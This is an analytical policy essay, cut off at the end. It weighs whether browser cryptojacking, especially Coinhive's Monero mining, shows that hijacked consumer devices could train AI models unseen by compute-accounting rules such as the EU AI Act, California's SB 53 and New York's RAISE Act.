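# Browser cryptojacking as evidence on whether consumer devices can escape AI compute accounting

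## The argument from cryptojacking and the terms it uses

Cryptojacking is mining cryptocurrency on someone's device without their consent. It spread quickly from September 2017, when a service called Coinhive made mining practical in an ordinary web browser. When a visitor opened a page, code in the page mined on the visitor's processor, and whoever had placed the code there collected the proceeds. This browser version is called drive-by mining because the visitor installs nothing.

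In AI policy, compute accounting means any scheme that records who holds AI computing power or how much of it went into a given model. Such schemes rely on the fact that developers have trained the most capable models in large datacentres full of specialised chips called accelerators, and these datacentres are hard to hide and have few owners.

In its strongest form, the argument from cryptojacking is that if strangers could borrow so many consumer devices to mine cryptocurrency, somebody could also borrow them to train an AI model, out of sight of datacentre inspectors. *How You Get Shot in the Back* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2018) reported mining code on 2,770 websites and estimated that it affected 10 million people a month. The block lists then in common use would have missed 53.9% of those sites. More than a fifth of the domains behind the mining lasted under nine days, while list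 maintainers took 10 to 20 days to issue an update. Different sites rarely paid into the same wallet, which suggested that there were many separate operators. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) explains why training on consumer machines would matter for policy. Compute gives governments a useful means of control because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and concentrated in a few supply chains, and a way of training on consumer machines would directly attack that bottleneck.

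The conclusion needs four claims to hold together:

1. Hidden use of consumer devices persists.
2. It can reach a scale that matters for AI.
3. The work can be AI training.
4. Existing compute accounting would miss it.

Browser mining is direct evidence only for the claim about persistence. It provides evidence about scale after some conversion, but it is no evidence that the hijacked machines could have trained an AI model.

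Even on persistence the record is mixed, partly because the word can refer to the practice, which has lasted, or to its hold on a particular device, which was weak. *STRIKE* (2026), a taxonomy of cybercrime, describes cryptojacking as often going unnoticed for long periods, though it also describes a move beyond browsers into cloud infrastructure and malware that runs in memory. Browser mining fell sharply when Coinhive closed in 2019, until criminals switched to other services, according to *Performance analysis of common browser extensions for cryptojacking detection* (2025). In *A Retrospective Analysis of User Exposure to (Illicit) Cryptocurrency Mining*, Holz, Perino and colleagues (2020) examined traffic from North American university networks and a European mobile operator with tens of millions of subscribers. They found that most users ran a very low risk of encountering a miner,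 much lower than website scans had suggested, and that any exposure was brief.

When visitors stay only briefly, the number of devices that run a miner is a poor guide to the computing power they supply. Eskandari, Leoutsarakos and colleagues (2018), in *A first look at browser-based cryptojacking*, obtained the records of an operator who ran a miner on more than 11,000 parked domains for about three months. The domains drew 105,580 visits averaging 24 seconds, equivalent to one browser running continuously for about 29 days, and the operator earned $7.69. Parked domains are an extreme case because visitors leave them so quickly, but the same calculation applies to any site with passing visitors.

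### Mining and training

A cryptocurrency records payments in a public ledger. No bank decides which payments go in next, so computers compete to do it. Each computer combines a batch of payments with an arbitrary number and runs the result through a hash function, a formula whose output nobody can predict without computing it. If the output meets a target, the computer adds its batch to the ledger and earns new coins. Almost every output misses the target, so the computer keeps changing the number and guessing again. The hash rate is the number of guesses per second.

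Eskandari and colleagues cite an expected time of 425 years for a lone desktop processor to solve Bitcoin's puzzle at 10 million guesses a second. Miners therefore join a mining pool, a service that divides the guessing among its members and shares the reward according to effort. Members prove their effort by submitting guesses that nearly solve the puzzle. Pooled mining works well in browsers because no guess depends on any other. If a visitor leaves after 24 seconds, the operator loses only the guesses that the visitor's machine would have made next.

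Training a language model is much harder to spread across many machines than mining is. A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. During training, chips process a batch of text, measure the error in the model's predictions, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. The next batch starts from the adjusted parameters. When many machines share the job, each computes an adjustment from its own portion of the data, and the machines must combine these adjustments to keep their copies of the parameters consistent. This step, called synchronisation, requires them to exchange a lot of data.

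*How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, shows how much data the machines would have to exchange. A model the size of DeepSeek v3 has 671 billion parameters and needs about 235,000 updates. Over a home connection uploading 60 megabits a second, exchanging a single update would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years. These figures assume that the machines synchronise after every update. Newer methods let each machine take up to 500 steps before it synchronises, which cuts the traffic accordingly, with some loss of quality.

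Researchers disagree about whether a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, could be trained over the internet. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, says it is almost impossible to train one across a network of ordinary computers because the internet is too slow and unreliable. In a later analysis, Epoch AI is more optimistic about bandwidth and judges frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible, but doubts that anyone outside the big companies will gather enough machines this decade. Neither assessment covers training in browser tabs, which may close within a minute.

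### Counting computation

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication or an addition, on numbers stored in a format that allows fractions. Training compute is a total, measured in FLOP. The speed of a machine, or of a pool of machines, is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. The difference is like that between litres and litres per second. Writers often confuse the two units, partly because many use "FLOPS" for the speed and "FLOPs" for the plural of FLOP.

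The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer developers two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the fraction of that peak the run achieves. In one European Commission example, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, widely used accelerators with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s. At 50% utilisation, that gives about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

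The other method needs no knowledge of the hardware:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations while the chips work out the correction. The estimate suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. For a small model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, it gives 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹², or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. That would take nearly five years on one H100 running at half its peak speed, or less than two days on a thousand of them.

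Analysts often express large amounts of computing speed in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each type of chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The 989 trillion FLOP/s given above is the H100's 16-bit rating, and the chip is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so converting H100-equivalents back to FLOP/s depends on the number format. Epoch AI warns that ratings on paper are an imperfect proxy for real performance. Its tally covers only dedicated AI accelerators, so the world total of 15.7 million H100-equivalents it gave in December 2025 leaves out every phone and laptop.

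In *BOINC*, which describes the software behind many projects that run on lent computers, Anderson (2019) estimated that the world had over 2 billion desktops and laptops. Their combined peak would be 6,000 exaFLOP/s (6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s) if all were current models. About 700,000 devices were actually taking part, and together they averaged 93 petaFLOP/s (9.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s), about 1/65,000 of that peak. Treating the larger figure as available capacity ignores most of the difficulty of getting computation from these devices.

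Even the smaller figure, 93 petaFLOP/s, would on paper supply the 7.5 × 10²² FLOP of the small model above in a little over nine days. That assumes the machines could spend every operation on training, and there is good reason to think they could not. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, caution against translating the raw speed of a scientific volunteer project into AI terms, because the workloads are so different, and they leave open how much computing anyone could pool from consumer graphics chips. Hash rates are an even worse guide, because hashing is mostly whole-number and bit-level arithmetic, which has no direct equivalent in FLOP/s.

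### Hijacked, lent and paid-for devices

People who discuss borrowed computing often use one word, usually "volunteer", for arrangements that differ greatly in what the device's owner knows and gets.

A hijacked device works for someone else without its owner's consent. Cryptojacking is a form of hijacking, whether the website's operator or an intruder planted the miner. A lent device works for a project that its owner chose, as in volunteer computing. Anderson describes how owners install a program, pick the projects they want to support and can limit when and how hard the machine works. The program runs at the lowest priority and is meant to go unnoticed in daily use, but the owner knows it is there because they installed it. The project also has to recruit in public.

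The newest arrangement pays device owners. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model with 1.2 billion parameters on machines whose owners earned cryptocurrency tokens according to how much their contributions improved it. Anyone with an internet connection could join without approval or identification, including owners of home computers, but the design favoured stronger hardware. Each round used only the 15 best-scoring contributions, and the formula paid an owner of ten graphics chips more for entering them as one powerful participant than as ten weak ones.

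"Volunteer" properly describes only lent devices, and evidence about one arrangement does not apply to another without further argument. A lent pool may be large and stable because the devices' owners are willing. The operator of a hijacked pool lacks that goodwill and has to hide from the owners as well as from any regulator. The operator of a paid pool may be open with participants and still leave a regulator with no names.

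### Distributed and decentralised training

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed from decentralised training. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates the work across distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. In decentralised training, a community contributes the machines and no central body coordinates them. They say nobody had fully eliminated central coordination by mid-2025, since some server or organisation still played a central role. In practice, it is simpler to ask whether the machines belong to one party or to many.

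Mixing up the terms leads to misplaced reassurance as well as misplaced alarm. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that fears of governments losing track of computing power are overstated because only around a dozen companies own datacentres that could supply a frontier training run, even one spread across multiple locations. The article's headline refers to "decentralized" training, but their point is about distributed training, so it does little to settle what happens if the machines are in people's homes.

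A hijacked pool would fit neither category well, because its machines would belong to thousands of people but one operator would have to hand out the work and collect the results. That operator would need a coordinating server of some kind, which investigators could look for.

### Uncovered and unseen computation

"Escape" has two meanings in this debate, and they call for different remedies. Hobbyists who train a small model on their own gaming PCs, below every legal threshold, aren't evading any rule, because none covers what they are doing. If that is a problem, legislators can solve it only by changing the rules.

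Other computation is covered by a rule but goes undetected. Kryś and colleagues discuss one example, "compute structuring", in which a developer splits one large run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees enough to raise a question. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares it to the financial structuring that people use to get around money-laundering rules, and describes the trend as unfavourable for any mechanism that depends on seeing whole clusters.

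Whether using consumer devices would avoid a rule or only make violations harder to detect depends on what the rule counts. The European Commission's hardware formula covers "GPUs or other hardware units" wherever they are, so a duty based on a model's total training compute would still apply if training moved to laptops, though the compute would be hard to detect. A duty to register large clusters might not apply to the laptops at all.

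Cryptojacking was mostly a failure of detection. Eskandari and colleagues recount that New Jersey's attorney general settled with the developers of Tidbit, a browser miner, in May 2015, more than two years before Coinhive appeared. The attorney general insisted that websites notify people and let them opt out before using their processors.

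## What the compute rules count

Model-based compute rules count the operations that went into a model, wherever the chips are. Facility-based rules count the machines in one place, so they exclude home computers by design, however many work together.

The EU, California and New York all apply their thresholds to a model's total compute, so home computers offer less of a legal loophole than the argument from cryptojacking implies. Enforcement is weaker, because regulators mostly learn that total from whoever trained the model, if they learn it at all.

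| Scheme | What counts | Threshold | Who reports | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute of a model | 10²⁵ FLOP | The model's provider | In force, with fines possible since August |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute of a model | 10²⁶ operations | The model's developer | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | Training compute of a model | 10²⁶ operations | The model's developer | Takes effect in January 2027 |
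| US Executive Order 14110 | Speed and networking of one datacentre; also training compute | 10²⁰ operations a second and 100 Gbit/s; 10²⁶ operations | The cluster's owner; the model's developer | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Chips in a cluster; also training compute | 16 H100-equivalents; 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Signatory governments | Proposal only |
| US chip export controls | Performance of a single chip | Varies by type of chip | The exporter | In force |

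### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which the Commission will normally treat a model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, as general-purpose. That status brings lighter duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

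Anderson's volunteer pool, at 93 petaFLOP/s, would need about 12 days to reach 10²³ FLOP and nearly three and a half years to reach 10²⁵, even if every operation went into training.

A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after crossing the 10²⁵ threshold or learning that it will. Providers reserve computing power before a large run starts, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total in advance. In the notification, they give that estimate to two significant figures and explain their method. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%.

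Both of the Commission's formulas can be used for training outside a datacentre. For the hardware formula, a provider with a mixture of machines uses a weighted average of their peak speeds. If the number of machines changes during the run, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results. This method suits a pool of home computers, whose owners come and go, at least as well as it suits a datacentre. The other formula is based on parameters and training tokens, so a dense model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10²⁵ FLOP at about 17 trillion tokens on any hardware.

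The European Commission also says providers should count the computation that generated private training data, including data they later threw away. If they build a model by merging several others, they should add up the computation behind all of them, so training the parts in separate places does not lower the total. If a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger "parent" model, a technique called distillation, they may leave out the computation used to train the parent. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* identified distillation as a possible way to stay under the European threshold. A company could exploit this weakness entirely within its own datacentre, without using consumer devices.

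Home computers can more realistically adapt an existing model than train a large one from scratch. Under the European rules, someone who modifies another developer's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than Anderson's volunteer pool could perform in a year. Hobbyists who adapt large open models on their own PCs will therefore almost always fall outside the rule, as the Commission evidently intends.

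If thousands of home computers trained a model, its provider would have to report it. The European Commission says that when a collaborative has individuals or organisations develop a model for it, the provider is usually the coordinator, though it might be the collaborative itself. Lending a computer would not by itself give the owner a duty to report. By the same reasoning, whoever hijacked devices to train a model would be responsible for that model. In either case someone would be legally responsible, though the authorities may not know who.

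One real limit on the Act's reach is that its duties fall only on people who place a model on the EU market, which includes uploading it to a public repository for free in the course of a commercial activity. Keeping a model private doesn't necessarily avoid these duties. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models they use only internally are out of scope. The Commission's examples of covered internal use include use that is essential to a service for others or that affects people's rights. A criminal who trained a model and used it alone would be harder to fit into these categories, whether the training ran on hijacked browsers or rented H100s.

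The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Just before these powers began, its evaluation unit had only 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). There are also no official technical standards for general-purpose models, and the Commission had not yet requested any, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

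*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. That would put it even further beyond the reach of a pool of home computers. But the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. If someone trained a dangerous model on home machines using less compute than the threshold, this power would be more useful than the threshold itself, provided the Commission knew the model existed.

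### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. It applies to any "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained a model above that threshold or started training one intending to cross it. The total includes the original run, later fine-tuning and other material changes. The definition does not mention the type of chip, its owner or its location.

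The compute rules count only operations used to train a model, whether whole-number or floating-point. Cryptocurrency mining uses whole-number operations but doesn't train a model, so a laptop hijacked to mine for a year would add nothing to anyone's compute total.

The threshold determines which developers the law covers, but the transparency report they must publish need not state the number of operations. The report lists the developer's website and a means of contact, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Each developer therefore works out privately whether it has crossed the threshold. The law does not set up an inventory of computing power that would include either laptops or data center chips such as the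 H100.

New York's version deals more explicitly with collective projects. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but its definition of "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which California's definitions do not mention. The New York act also covers models developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part" in the state. Read literally, it would cover a sufficiently large training run even if only a few of the participating PCs were in Brooklyn.

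Being within scope might not burden such a group much. As in California, the heavier duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. A volunteer collective would not have that much revenue, and a criminal group would not declare it. New York's civil penalty clause refers only to these large developers, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The drafters were thinking of companies. A group that somehow trained a frontier model on borrowed devices would have to give the state a short public report, but it would not face a fine under that clause for failing to do so.

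California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, a much-revised version that brought it close to California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened for large developers, who have until 1 January 2027 to register. They provide their names, addresses, owners and contacts, but no information about their chips.

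Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, as the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress could override all these state laws. In one attempt in June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives proposed overriding state AI rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

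### The datacentre rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, contained both kinds of rule. Developers had to report models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anyone with a large computing cluster had to report it, whatever it was used for. A cluster qualified if its machines were in a single datacentre, were connected by networking faster than 100 gigabits a second, and had a combined theoretical maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. That speed corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit rating, or half as many at their 8-bit rating.

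Anderson's figure for the combined peak speed of the world's home computers is 60 times the order's speed threshold. The order still would not have counted them, because they are not in one datacentre. Their connections are also too slow, since the order's networking threshold was about 1,700 times the 60 megabits a second that Epoch AI used for home uploads.

These conditions made sense for a rule about datacentres. In 2023 a frontier model needed thousands of accelerators close together with very fast links between them, and a datacentre owner can report a cluster's size and networking without knowing what customers run on it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the order showed that such reporting is administratively workable, but notes that nobody tested its accuracy against people trying to avoid it.

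Harned warned early that new methods of distributed training might let a developer train a frontier model without triggering the duties on clusters. In one part of the order, even the model threshold depended on the cluster test, because a model counted as capable of malicious cyber activity only if its 10²⁶ operations had taken place in a datacentre that met that test.

California's SB 1047, which preceded SB 53, used the same figures for speed and networking but dropped the requirement for a single datacentre. That change would have helped cover a company that linked several sites by fast cable, but not home computers, which would still have fallen short of the networking figure. The governor vetoed the bill, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

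### A treaty with much lower limits

In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed far stricter rules in a draft treaty meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence prematurely. It would require registration of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, a tiny fraction of the size in the executive order. It would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

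Sixteen H100s running at half their 16-bit peak perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At that rate, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about two weeks and 10²⁴ in four years. An unregistered cluster just under the registration limit could therefore do a small amount of training that ought to be monitored, but it could hardly finish a banned run before the model was out of date.

Home computers are a bigger problem for this arrangement than for any of the laws above. An ordinary gaming PC is far below 16 H100-equivalents, so its owner would have nothing to register. A few hundred such PCs would together exceed the limit, but registration would cover them only if inspectors treated machines in separate homes as one cluster, and only the coordinator would be in a position to declare it.

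The limits on training would apply to the pool regardless, and they are low enough for the pool to reach. Anderson's volunteer devices would pass 10²² FLOP in 30 hours and 10²⁴ in about four months, again assuming that they did nothing but train. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, two models trained over the internet though not on home computers, both passed the lower limit. Whether consumer devices can escape compute accounting therefore depends partly on where governments set the threshold. The issue is remote at 10²⁶ FLOP but becomes a practical problem for the treaty's enforcers at 10²².

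### Controls on the chips themselves

US export controls count chips rather than models or buildings. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China based on each chip's performance, and it tightened the rules a year later. The exporter must determine whether a chip needs a licence.

This count can include consumer devices. Nvidia told investors in October 2023 that the tightened rules covered its RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, alongside the H100. Most phones and laptops are far too weak to be included. The rules assess chips one at a time, so they don't cover weak chips even when there are a million of them.

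According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, export controls rely on officials being able to confirm where a chip ends up after its sale, notice when someone diverts it through a third country, and stop restricted buyers from combining many less powerful chips or renting computing power from a cloud company. The controls themselves provide no way to do any of this. They are even less able to prevent hijacking, because the hijacker buys and ships nothing and uses chips that are already in people's homes.

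Proposals in Congress to track chips address diversion. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location, and would require exporters to tell the government if a chip turned up in the wrong place. This might well help against smugglers, but it would reveal little about a PC that a stranger was using remotely, because the tracker would still show the graphics card in its buyer's home.

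### Which advantages of compute survive in the home

Regulators had good reasons to choose compute over data or algorithms. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that training a model requires compute, that more compute generally produces a more capable model, and that developers can estimate how much they will use before they start. Frontier training also costs millions of dollars and usually needs specialised hardware, so a threshold can apply to a few rich developers without affecting small companies and individual researchers. The article recommends using the threshold as a first filter that prompts closer scrutiny, since compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

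The three properties that make compute useful to governments, that it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, depend on large sites to very different degrees.

Quantifying compute does not depend on them at all, which is why model-based laws can ignore location.

Whether a government can deny people compute depends more on the type of chip than on the site. A government can refuse a licence for a shipment of H100s because few companies make such chips and buyers need many of them, but it cannot practically take away the PCs that people already own.

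Detectability is the property that depends most on size. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes what inspectors could look for, including power consumption, heat from buildings and cloud companies' billing records. Software that examines power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative tests, but it does worse when the work is spread across several providers. Even at a single site, power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as a climate simulation.

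Spreading the work among homes removes most of these signs. Training BLOOM, a large open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Split among 500 homes, that would be 300 watts each, less than many gaming PCs draw during a game. Home machines would be less efficient, so the real figure would be higher, but not high enough for an electricity company to find it unusual.

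Regulators depend more on self-reporting when training happens on home computers than when it happens in a datacentre. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, US and UK have no independent technical means of checking developers' compute figures or detecting unreported training runs. With a large company, regulators can at least compare the figures with chip purchases, electricity contracts and information from employees, whom SB 53 protects if they report violations. With a pool of home computers, they may have only the finished model. If the developer publishes it, anyone can count its parameters, but calculating the compute also requires the number of training tokens, which is not visible in the same way. A volunteer project that recruits in public would probably disclose that number, but someone who had hijacked the computers would have a strong reason to withhold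 it.

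## Coinhive: how browser mining worked and how much computing it gathered

Coinhive became notorious for using people's computers without asking, but its first users were willing. In July 2017 Dominic Szablewski, a German programmer, tested a cryptocurrency miner on pr0gramm, an image board he had founded ten years earlier and later sold. Members could earn a premium account by opening a separate page and letting it mine. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2018) quotes him as saying the test went so well that he built a service for any website, found he couldn't run it alone, and handed it over to a company.

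Coinhive opened on 14 September 2017 and offered website owners a way to earn money without advertising. It did not require them to get their visitors' permission. Three days later, people caught The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, mining on visitors' machines without telling them. Ad blockers began to block the code within a week of the launch, and imitators appeared a few days after that, according to Eskandari and colleagues' timeline.

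Intruders also used Coinhive, planting its miner on the fact-checking site PolitiFact in October. In February 2018 they altered Browsealoud, a component that reads web pages aloud, and about 4,200 websites that used it began to mine, including the site of the UK's data protection regulator. Advertisements carrying the miner ran on YouTube in five countries for nearly a week. By March nearly 32,000 websites contained Coinhive's code, though nobody could tell how many of their owners had put it there. An intruder who altered one popular component could recruit the devices of visitors to thousands of sites with little effort.

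### Why Monero suited ordinary processors

Programmers had written browser miners for Bitcoin as early as 2011. Bitcoin's puzzle gets harder as the whole network gets faster, so these miners stopped being worthwhile once companies sold chips built only to mine Bitcoin. *Digging into Browser-based Crypto Mining* (Rüth, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2018) found just 31 copies of one of these early miners among 138 million web domains.

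Coinhive instead mined Monero, a cryptocurrency launched in 2014. Monero's hash function at the time, CryptoNight, needed about 2 megabytes of memory for each guess in progress and constantly read from and wrote to that memory. A modern PC processor can fit this in its cache, a small store of very fast memory on the chip. Graphics cards have slower memory, so they lose much of their usual advantage. Eskandari and colleagues thought specialised mining chips couldn't hold enough memory to compete at all.

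As a result, mining speeds differed unusually little between devices. *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* (2018) reports tests of Coinhive's miner on several processors. A fast desktop chip computed 115 hashes a second, one laptop chip 90, a weaker laptop chip 36, and the chip in Apple's phones of the time 35. Only a cheap phone chip with a small cache fell far behind, at 12.

In spring 2018 the manufacturer Bitmain announced a specialised machine for mining CryptoNight. Monero's developers changed the puzzle on 6 April to shut the machine out and keep ordinary computers competitive. The network promptly lost almost 80% of its computing power, according to *On legitimate mining of cryptocurrency in the browser* (Venskutonis, Collison and Hao, 2018). The size of the drop led people to suspect that specialised machines had already been mining for some time.

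Laptops could compete at mining Monero because its developers wanted them to, and changed the mining rules when laptops fell behind. Nobody does this for AI training, where developers have good reason to take full advantage of accelerators. Browser mining's success is therefore weak evidence of how well laptops would do at other work.

### How a visitor joined the pool, and who got the money

When someone opened a page containing the miner, the browser downloaded it with the rest of the page and connected to Coinhive's pool. A key in the page identified the account to credit. The pool sent the browser a target and a condensed version of the payments waiting to be added to Monero's ledger, and the browser began guessing. The browser sent back each guess that met the target. Mining stopped when the visitor closed the page.

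The pool's target was far easier to meet than Monero's own. In an example from *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild*, one guess in 256 meets the pool's target on average, so the pool credits 256 hashes for each success. A browser making 80 guesses a second would report about once every three seconds, and each report would contain little more than a number and its hash. This takes far less bandwidth than synchronisation, and an ordinary home connection could easily handle it.

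Occasionally a guess also met Monero's real target, and the pool earned new coins. Coinhive kept 30% and credited 70% to the account behind the key, which on a hacked site belonged to the intruder. In May 2018 it paid 0.00005749 Monero for a million hashes, about 1.3 US cents. At 80 hashes a second, a browser needed three and a half hours to produce a million, so an hour of one visitor's processor time earned the account holder a little over a third of a cent. Mining paid only on sites with very large audiences who stayed a while. Hong and colleagues classed 40% of the mining sites they found as entertainment or adult sites, many of them offering pirated films and games.

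Coinhive also made money from abuse of its own service. If the owner of a hacked site complained, Coinhive cancelled the intruder's key, but the code on the site kept mining and Coinhive then kept all the proceeds. Coinhive changed this practice only after KrebsOnSecurity reported it.

### Why Coinhive closed

On 26 February 2019 Coinhive announced that it would shut down on 8 March. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2019), it said that mining in browsers was no longer "economically viable". Coinhive's hash rate had dropped by more than half after Monero's mining puzzle last changed, and the puzzle was due to change again on 9 March. Monero's price had also dropped by more than 85% in a year. Troy Mursch, a researcher who had tracked the service, told KrebsOnSecurity (2019) that most of the criminals had already moved to pools with lower fees.

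Users who had earned less than 0.02 Monero, then worth about a dollar, received no payout. The operator with 11,000 parked domains had earned 0.024 Monero and would barely have qualified for one.

By its own account, Coinhive shut down because Monero's price was low, not because of police or regulators. It's hard to know how far this applies to AI. Someone who hijacked browsers to train a model would not care about Monero's price. But even a small miner produced something its operator could sell immediately, whereas a model a tenth of the way through training is worth very little.

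### How many browsers and how much money

Rüth and colleagues searched for miners in two ways. First, they downloaded the beginning of the home page at about 138 million domains, covering .com, .net and .org addresses and the million most popular sites, and compared the code with a public block list. Second, they opened the .org addresses and the popular sites in a real browser and looked for the miners' program code as it loaded. Among the popular sites, the browser method found 737 miners. The block list caught 129 of them, which gives the reported figure of "up to" 5.7 times more miners. On .org addresses the ratio was about three. Fewer than 0.08% of the sites had miners, and Coinhive supplied about three-quarters of those miners.

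A count of websites doesn't measure how much computing they gathered, so the researchers also examined Monero's ledger. The ledger hides who receives each payment. But Coinhive had to send its visitors a mathematical fingerprint of the payments it was trying to add, and anyone could ask its servers for work. For four weeks, the researchers requested new work every half second and stored the fingerprints. If a new block in the ledger (a batch of payments) matched one of them, Coinhive's visitors had mined it. A match couldn't happen by chance, because every block includes the payment to whoever mined it.

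Coinhive mined a median of 8.5 of Monero's 720 daily blocks, or 1.18%. The Monero network was making 462 million hashes a second, so Coinhive's share was about 5.5 million. Rüth and colleagues assumed that a browser makes 20 to 100 hashes a second, so between 58,000 and 292,000 browsers would have had to mine around the clock. They regard their block count as a lower bound. Coinhive had claimed a momentary peak of 13.5 million hashes a second in its first weeks.

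Hong and colleagues instead estimated the scale of mining from website traffic. They found their 2,770 mining sites by examining 853,936 pages from the 100,000 most popular websites and the sites these linked to. For each mining site, they multiplied the number of visits by the average visit length, using estimates from the traffic-analysis company SimilarWeb. They assumed that each visitor's processor made 50 hashes a second and drew 32.5 watts, half the rated power of a common desktop chip. Besides the 10 million affected users a month, they estimated that mining used 278,000 kilowatt-hours of extra electricity a day (as much as 9,300 American homes use) and earned the operators $59,000 a day.

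These figures don't fit together well. At 32.5 watts, 278,000 kilowatt-hours is about 8.6 million hours of mining, so 10 million people would each have had to spend about 50 minutes a day on mining pages. By the study's own formula, that much mining would have earned about $30,000, half the published figure. Earning $59,000 a day would have required mining about 54 of Monero's 720 daily blocks. Coinhive was mining eight or nine a day, and it ran the pool for about half of the sites that Hong and colleagues monitored.

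*Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* used the same kind of model and produced a much lower estimate. Its 1,939 active mining sites averaged 24,721 visitors a day, who stayed for about three minutes, and each site earned roughly $5.80 a day.

| Study | Basis of the estimate | Coverage | Price of one Monero | Dollars a day | Monero a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Visits, their length and an assumed speed | 2,770 sites | $221 | 59,000 | 267 |
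| *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* | The same, after Coinhive's 30% fee | 1,939 sites | $225 | 11,200 | 50 |
| Rüth and colleagues | Blocks in the ledger, before the fee | All of Coinhive | $120 | 5,400 | 45 |

The estimates differ partly because Monero lost almost half its value between the earlier studies and the later one. Converted from dollars back to Monero, the lower two estimates are close. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the audience model, which assumes that every visitor mines for the whole visit, including those with an ad blocker or a slow phone. The choice of sites also matters, because a few very large sites, such as The Pirate Bay with 211 million visits a month, dominate the totals.

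The ledger is much better evidence of Coinhive's computing power, because it records work that browsers actually did. Hong and colleagues' figures are more useful as a generous estimate of how much computing power all browser mining might have had at its peak.

### Electricity and useful work

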